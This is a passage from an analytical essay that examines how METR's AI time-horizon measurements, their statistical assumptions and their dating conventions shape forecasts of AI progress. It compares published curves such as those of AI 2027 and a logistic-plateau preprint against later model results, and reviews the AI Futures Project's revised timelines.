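All four horizons lie within METR's published interval for the model, though the last is barely inside it. The alternatives make recent growth look slower, but even the slowest growth in the table is faster than the long-run trend, which doubles every 196 days. They therefore weaken the evidence for an acceleration but don't remove it.

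Changing the task suite can have the opposite effect. When METR moved to its current tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These shifts made the overall trend steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2024 also fell from 109 to 89 days, which made growth look more than a fifth faster even though no AI model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

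### When equal ratios are not equally hard

METR's method assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's second statistical model drops this assumption. It gives each task $i$ a difficulty $\theta_i$ and each AI $j$ an ability $\alpha_j$, with

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \text{family and task effects}$$

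Here $T_i$ is the human time. The function $f$ converts that time into expected difficulty, and the extra effects allow tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. METR's approach amounts to making $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let $f$ take any shape that never decreases, which is how they found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, $f$ is close to a straight line.

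An AI's 50% horizon is the human time at which $f$ equals $\alpha_j/\beta$. If ability rises steadily, the horizon therefore grows faster across the flat stretch of $f$ and then returns to its usual pace. Someone looking only at horizons would see an acceleration followed by a slowdown, even though the AI models had improved at a constant rate.

On held-out task families, this model predicted success better than the shared-$\beta$ method on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. It changed horizons most for AIs in the 2-to-15-minute range. For the strongest AIs, its success curves were almost the same as METR's. The long-run exponential trend therefore remains largely intact, but a trend line that starts in 2024 begins with some of the AIs whose horizons are most in doubt.

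Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the estimated abilities directly. After a simple rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.996, a closer match than the new model's own horizons gave. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on its tasks better than it tracks the task lengths on its axis.

This matters for forecasts of horizons of months or years. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why $f$ should stay straight beyond the current limit of 30 hours. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise quickly without unusual progress in ability, and a steep stretch would make them stall. In one sense, the AI Futures Project predicts a flat stretch when it argues that doublings get easier as horizons lengthen. But if the flatness came only from the tasks METR happened to choose, the resulting superexponential growth would be weak evidence of similar growth on other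 work.

### Release dates and completion dates

The horizontal axis has errors too, because METR plots AI models by release date rather than by the date they finished training. titotal illustrates this with a delay between the two dates that shrinks from seven months for GPT-4 to one month about two years later.

Suppose that ability doubles every five months when models are dated by when they were finished, but a chart dates them by release. If the delay between finishing and release shrinks by six months over a 24-month period, the models released in that period cover 30 months of development. The chart then shows six doublings in 24 months, or one every four months. Before and after that period, when the delay is constant, the chart shows the correct doubling time of five months, so progress falsely appears to speed up and then slow down.

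Within the 24 months, the line is steeper but still straight because, as titotal also points out, a delay that shrinks at a constant rate changes only the slope. The line bends when the delay starts or stops changing. titotal also cautions that GPT-4 probably improved during the seven months before its release. The finished version that METR tested did not exist when the initial training ended, so moving its date back by the full seven months would overcorrect.

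A growing delay between a model's completion and its release hides acceleration in a chart that uses release dates. If companies start holding models back, and the delay grows from one month to four over a year of releases, those releases cover only nine months of development. A true doubling time of three months then looks like four. Adding unreleased models to a chart, as METR did for Anthropic, can create an apparent jump in progress if the chart dates public models by release and internal ones by completion, because the internal models then appear too early relative to the others.

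### Horizons on companies' own work

Even a perfect measurement of METR's tasks could give the wrong shape for the trend in AI's usefulness in real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmark-based horizons with results OpenAI and Google have published for their agents on internal tasks. OpenAI's results span several months, while Google's cover one period. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

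Horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high on this comparison. Some of the gap was expected, because METR measures how long a task takes people who are new to it. A constant gap would only delay the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at one doubling every 130 days.

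Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew so slowly from June to October 2026. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a longer period. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight. Fitting METR's S-curve to those two bands, with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

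| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

OpenAI's own capabilities index rose at 16.4 points a year. At that pace, if five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, the 80% horizon should have grown 3.8 times in those seven months, so this calculation supports Naam's claim at 80%. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is much closer to METR's recent trend. The 80% values are also less reliable, because they require extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the calculation.

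The two horizons grow at different rates because the success curve became shallower. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks without becoming equally dependable on short ones. Impossible tasks could contribute to this. If no one could do 15% of the tasks, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

The records also lack a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running models. If researchers split their requests equally between the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they came to trust the agents more and made 70% of their requests for code, the rate would fall to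 41% with no change in ability. If they learned to avoid requests that agents handle poorly, the rate would rise, also with no change in ability.

A critic writing as Mouthy Infidel argued that exponential growth on METR's chart and other measures suggests very short timelines. Hanania replies in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, citing Naam's comparison as evidence that such graphs can mislead. He prefers to judge AI by market indicators.

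METR already accepts much of the criticism about levels. On its results page, METR says that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. In its note on limits, METR adds that companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, so it is hard to build an automatically graded benchmark that does not overstate real performance. If companies do more of this training each year, the overstatement will grow, and steady progress in real work will look like acceleration on the benchmark.

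OpenAI's records fit that explanation at 80% reliability, but they come from one company and cover only months. A changing mix of tasks could account for the same pattern. OpenAI could distinguish between the two explanations by giving each new model the same sample of old research requests and having its researchers judge the results.

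## How the curves did on data that came afterwards

A backcast tests a curve on data that the forecaster could have seen before choosing the curve. Forecasters can avoid this problem by waiting for new data. Lifland and Jurkovic published their timelines model in April 2025, and METR has since tested many AI models that nobody outside the AI companies had seen at the time.

### Three curves from April 2025

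The table compares measured 80% horizons with those predicted by *AI 2027*'s shrinking-doublings curve and the two exponentials from earlier. Here, all three curves start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on 1 April 2025 and again assume that AI does not speed up research. All horizons are in minutes, and "old" and "new" refer to METR's TH1 and TH1.1 task suites.

| Model | Shrinking doublings | Exponential, 4.5 months | Exponential, 7 months | Measured |
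|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 29 | 29 | 23 | about 26 (old) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 52 | 50 | 32 | 27 (old), about 42 (new) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 81 | 72 | 41 | a little over 60 (new) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 141 | 111 | 54 | about 186 (new) |

The value for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from METR's experiment with careless failures, which nearly doubled the model's 80% horizon, to more than two hours. The value for Claude Mythos Preview is less certain, and Naam reads it off METR's chart as four hours. That model came out in April, but the table uses the month METR added it to its results page. Using April instead would lower all three predictions slightly.

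GPT-5's horizon is within about a fifth of a doubling of all three curves, so it doesn't help to choose between them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the closest curve depends on the task suite. Its horizon is 27 minutes on the old suite, which is below even the slow exponential, and 42 minutes on the new one, which is closer to the fast curves. That difference of 0.6 doublings is as large as the gap between the two exponentials at that date. The 15-minute starting value also comes from the old suite, so the later rows compare a forecast on one scale with measurements on another.

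By May 2026 the exponentials with 4.5-month and 7-month doubling times were a full doubling apart, and Claude Mythos Preview was above both. If models scatter around the trend by 0.7 doublings, as in the earlier examples, its horizon of 186 minutes is about 15 times as likely under the 4.5-month exponential as under the 7-month one. It is only about 1.5 times as likely under a curve with shrinking doubling times as under the 4.5-month exponential, because those two curves were only a third of a doubling apart. Thirteen months of new data therefore provided a good deal of evidence about the growth rate but almost none about whether doubling times were shrinking. Even the evidence about the rate comes largely from one model, which may have been an unusually large step.

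The two fast curves stayed within a factor of two of each other until November 2026. For 1 December 2026 they give 12 hours and 5.4 hours, and the slow exponential gives 1.8 hours. By then, METR's suite no longer gave reliable estimates for the best models.

As a rough substitute, Naam infers 80% horizons of about six to nine hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three curves give 8.1, 4.3 and 1.6 hours for mid-October. The inferred values are again evidence against slow doubling, and they are somewhat closer to the shrinking-doublings curve. But they were not measured directly, and they assume that each doubling corresponds to five index points, which would no longer hold if doublings were getting easier.

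### One forecast too high and one too low

Other forecasters' predictions have also missed on the rate of growth more than on the shape of the curve. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that had seemed reasonably compelling to Greenblatt and might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings lower. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but no very large jump had followed. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 historically.

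A forecast made half a year later erred in the other direction. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (20th percentile 15 hours, 80th percentile 40 hours). The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure because growth might have sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the software forecasts much too conservative, but also warned against taking the 12 hours literally.

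Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9-hour horizon to 24 hours by the end of 2026 requires a doubling every 175 days. At METR's rate since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would reach 41 hours. Cotra's 24-hour forecast could therefore be too low even if growth stays exponential. Claude Opus 4.6 alone was also weak evidence against exponential growth, since GPT-5.4 came out in March with less than half its horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April was stronger evidence, even though it was above the 16-hour limit. It had already passed the 20th percentile of Cotra's forecast with more than eight months of the year left.

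### The S-curve of February 2026

A few weeks after Cotra's forecast, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (preprint, 9 February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They used the 15 record-setting models in METR's original data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025.

They first fitted a single logistic curve to the 50% horizons. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had dismissed a near-term plateau partly because their own logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

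On METR's original tasks, the record horizon was about an hour and a half in April 2025, with o3, and 110 minutes in July, with xAI's Grok 4. The fitted curve typically missed the data by only five minutes, and a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the ceiling must have been roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added on 19 December, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, with an interval wide enough to include that ceiling. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added 11 days after the preprint's date, started above the ceiling, at 5.3 hours.

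The second curve is the one that Ge and colleagues offer as an explanation. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for the base model and one for the ability to reason at length:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ and $r$ are the two logistic curves, and $r$ applies only to models trained to reason. By this account, base models improved rapidly until scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is a new breakthrough.

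The two-part curve was harder to refute at first because it agreed with METR's trend for the first five months, but both were too low. At METR's original seven-month doubling time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon would grow to only about five hours by July 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice that in February. The predicted plateau had not appeared by November. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review's account of METR's latest update, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That update used new tasks, so it can't show exactly how far off the two-part curve was.

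The preprint's measure of fit helps explain the failure. Ge and colleagues compared curves by their squared error in minutes, which gives almost all the weight to the newest models. A curve that put GPT-2's horizon at five minutes instead of two seconds would be wrong by more than seven doublings but add only 25 to the sum of squared errors. The single logistic curve had the lowest average squared error, at 27, compared with 204 for the two-part curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

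Another entry in that comparison shows that the scores are poor evidence of a curve's shape. Ge and colleagues also tried their two-part formula with exponentials in place of logistic curves. This version includes METR's exponential as the special case $\gamma_2 = 0$, so it could have matched METR's score. But its squared error was 2,875, because they fitted its parameters to the individual task results and not to the horizons. They acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in different ways is unfair, and that their curves have more parameters.

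Past data also count against the simplified model in the paper's mathematical proof. That model multiplies several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of such a product can only fall, because each factor slows down as it rises, but METR's measured growth rate went up in 2024. The fitted version avoids this problem by adding a new factor when reasoning models arrive, which is also why it cannot be used to predict whether another factor will follow.

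On its results page, METR gives a more general reason for not fitting logistic curves, which is that small differences in data from only the left side of the S can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues presented their work as an alternative, not a definitive rebuttal. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and called for later data to settle the question. Their curves did worse on the later data than the trend they criticized.

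Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the preprint first in a list of premature predictions that growth would level off, ahead of official forecasts that repeatedly predicted solar installations would stop accelerating. Scott Alexander, who also wrote the text of *AI 2027*, runs the blog. According to the post, every exponential ends eventually, but people who don't understand the process behind a trend should by default expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Under this rule, the AI trend, counted from 2019, would last a median of seven more years, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

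That default depends on when the trend began, and the post's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If the current fast rate began with a break in 2024, it was about two years old in 2026, and the same rule gives a 50% chance that it ends within two more years. *METR Time Horizons* forecast such a slowdown for 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though the forecast also covers 2027. The reported doubling time in November was 3.6 months, which matched the tenfold yearly growth the post had described at the start of the year.

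### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario by comparing many of its predictions with events and expressing the result as a pace. At a pace of 65%, a development that the scenario placed 13 months after publication would take 20 months. The project's first grading, in February 2026, found a pace of about 65%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concludes that if this pace holds, AI will automate coding in 2028. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months, which gives a date of March 2028.

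The 65% average combines very different scores. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that the grading put uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up people's work, at only 17% of what the project had predicted for that date. Company revenue scored 80%. According to the newsletter, the average mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, which are further from what AI does in practice. A project member replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast.

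AI Futures Project attributes the low score for uplift to its estimate for early 2025, which was too high. When the project published *AI 2027*, METR had not yet released its study finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025, uplift had reached roughly the level the project had assumed for the start of the year, which would mean that it was growing from a lower base, although the project admits that uplift is hard to measure.

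*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. At that pace, the same arithmetic gives an arrival date for the superhuman coder between May 2027 and the beginning of 2028.

It is hard to infer the shape of growth from its pace, however. If the shrinking-doublings curve runs at 65% of its original speed, the first doubling takes 6.9 months instead of 4.5, and the singularity comes after 69 months instead of 45. After 13 months, this slowed curve and an exponential with a seven-month doubling time differ by only about a tenth of a doubling, so a grader could give both the same score.

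A small delay can also mean a large difference in capability. At 80% of the scenario's pace, the world 20 months after publication is where the scenario was after 16 months, and the scenario's chart is very steep by then. Naam reads the chart as predicting that AI would handle tasks that take several months by November 2026, at least four doublings above the six to nine hours inferred from the Epoch index.

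### What changed in the revised forecasts

In 2025 the project's forecasts moved to later dates, and in 2026 they moved earlier three times. The table shows the median dates forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The first three rows are for the Automated Coder. The last is for a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

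| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | smaller research speed-ups before full automation |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster doubling time |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | new ways of estimating the coding milestone |
| November 2026, superhuman researcher | 2027 | 2027 | faster current progress, attributed mostly to AI |

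In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly changed the growth rate in their forecasts. Both had used a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, because the new task suite showed faster growth and the newest models had continued the trend since 2024. They also added those models' results, which raised the starting level. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

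A rough calculation compares the effects of the two main parts of Kokotajlo's change. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, the project's median assumption, with no research speed-up. Reaching three working years takes 45 months if the first doubling takes 5.5 months, and 32 months if it takes 4. Lowering the requirement to one working year saves only another two or three months. Changing the rate therefore saves about five times as much time as lowering the requirement, and neither change came from new evidence about the curve's shape.

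The August update gave the curve's shape a smaller role. Lifland and colleagues wrote that their time-horizon method had huge weaknesses, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Their simple version of the second assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially.

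Kokotajlo's values are that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The speed-up required for an Automated Coder is less uncertain than the required time horizon, but the current speed-up is highly uncertain. METR measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study but considered them too low because of who took part, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 times. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2 gives a date of about May 2029, and starting from 4 gives about September 2027.

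All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, but they remained very unsure. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's estimates that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. That put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

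They responded with several new forecasts. A straight-line extension of the recent pace, assuming no further help from automation, predicted a superhuman AI researcher by late 2027. An exponential fitted to employees' reports of their own productivity predicted one in mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their existing model that matched the speed-up of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well.

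Filtering is a natural way to update a model that is basically right, but when an observation lands in the most extreme 4% of a forecast, the model's structure may be wrong, and the few surviving runs may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked into what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusions. The observation is also a judgement. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up factor of only 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.2.

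This revision changed the expected shape of progress in calendar time, because an AI that speeds up research makes later progress faster. But it was not based on evidence that longer tasks are easier to reach, which is what the growth factor $d$ describes.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says forecasters moved too far. Tadepalli had published an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, but then became less comfortable with that position, for two reasons. First, METR studied the automation of AI research, whereas the project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Someone who expects a shortage of data from other fields to delay that second step has learned nothing new about it from METR. Second, more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration, and METR ruled out only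 faster growth in the computing power used for training. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much AI itself contributed. If they are right, the pace will depend on how long companies can keep increasing those inputs.

### What waiting for new data can and cannot fix

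Testing a curve on data that came after it was published guards against hindsight. Lifland and Jurkovic could not have tuned the 10% rule to match Claude Opus 4.6, and Ge and colleagues could not have left out the models that later passed their ceiling. A forward test also does not need GPT-2 or GPT-3, so it avoids the dispute over whether their horizons are meaningful. And it covers the period forecasters care about, whereas a backcast may test a growth pattern that has ended.

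The verdict can still depend on choices made after the fact about which forecasts to grade, which measures to include, how to weight them and when to stop. A grader who stopped at Claude Opus 4.5 would have preferred a slower curve than one who stopped at Claude Mythos Preview.

Flaws in the measure also affect the forward test. The test starts at 15 minutes, within the 2-to-30-minute range where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks differ little in difficulty, so a fast first doubling is weaker evidence of rapid progress than it appears. This doesn't explain the rise from about 42 to 186 minutes, which was outside that range, but estimated task lengths and changes of task suite affect those later values.

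The fast curves will soon be far enough apart to distinguish if the measurements hold up. By April 2027, the shrinking-doublings curve reaches an 80% horizon of 38 hours, while the 4.5-month exponential reaches 10 hours. That gap of almost two doublings is larger than METR's usual error bars. To measure it, though, METR would need tasks that take people a week or more and that someone has actually timed. It would also need to keep the same tasks long enough to test several generations of models on them.
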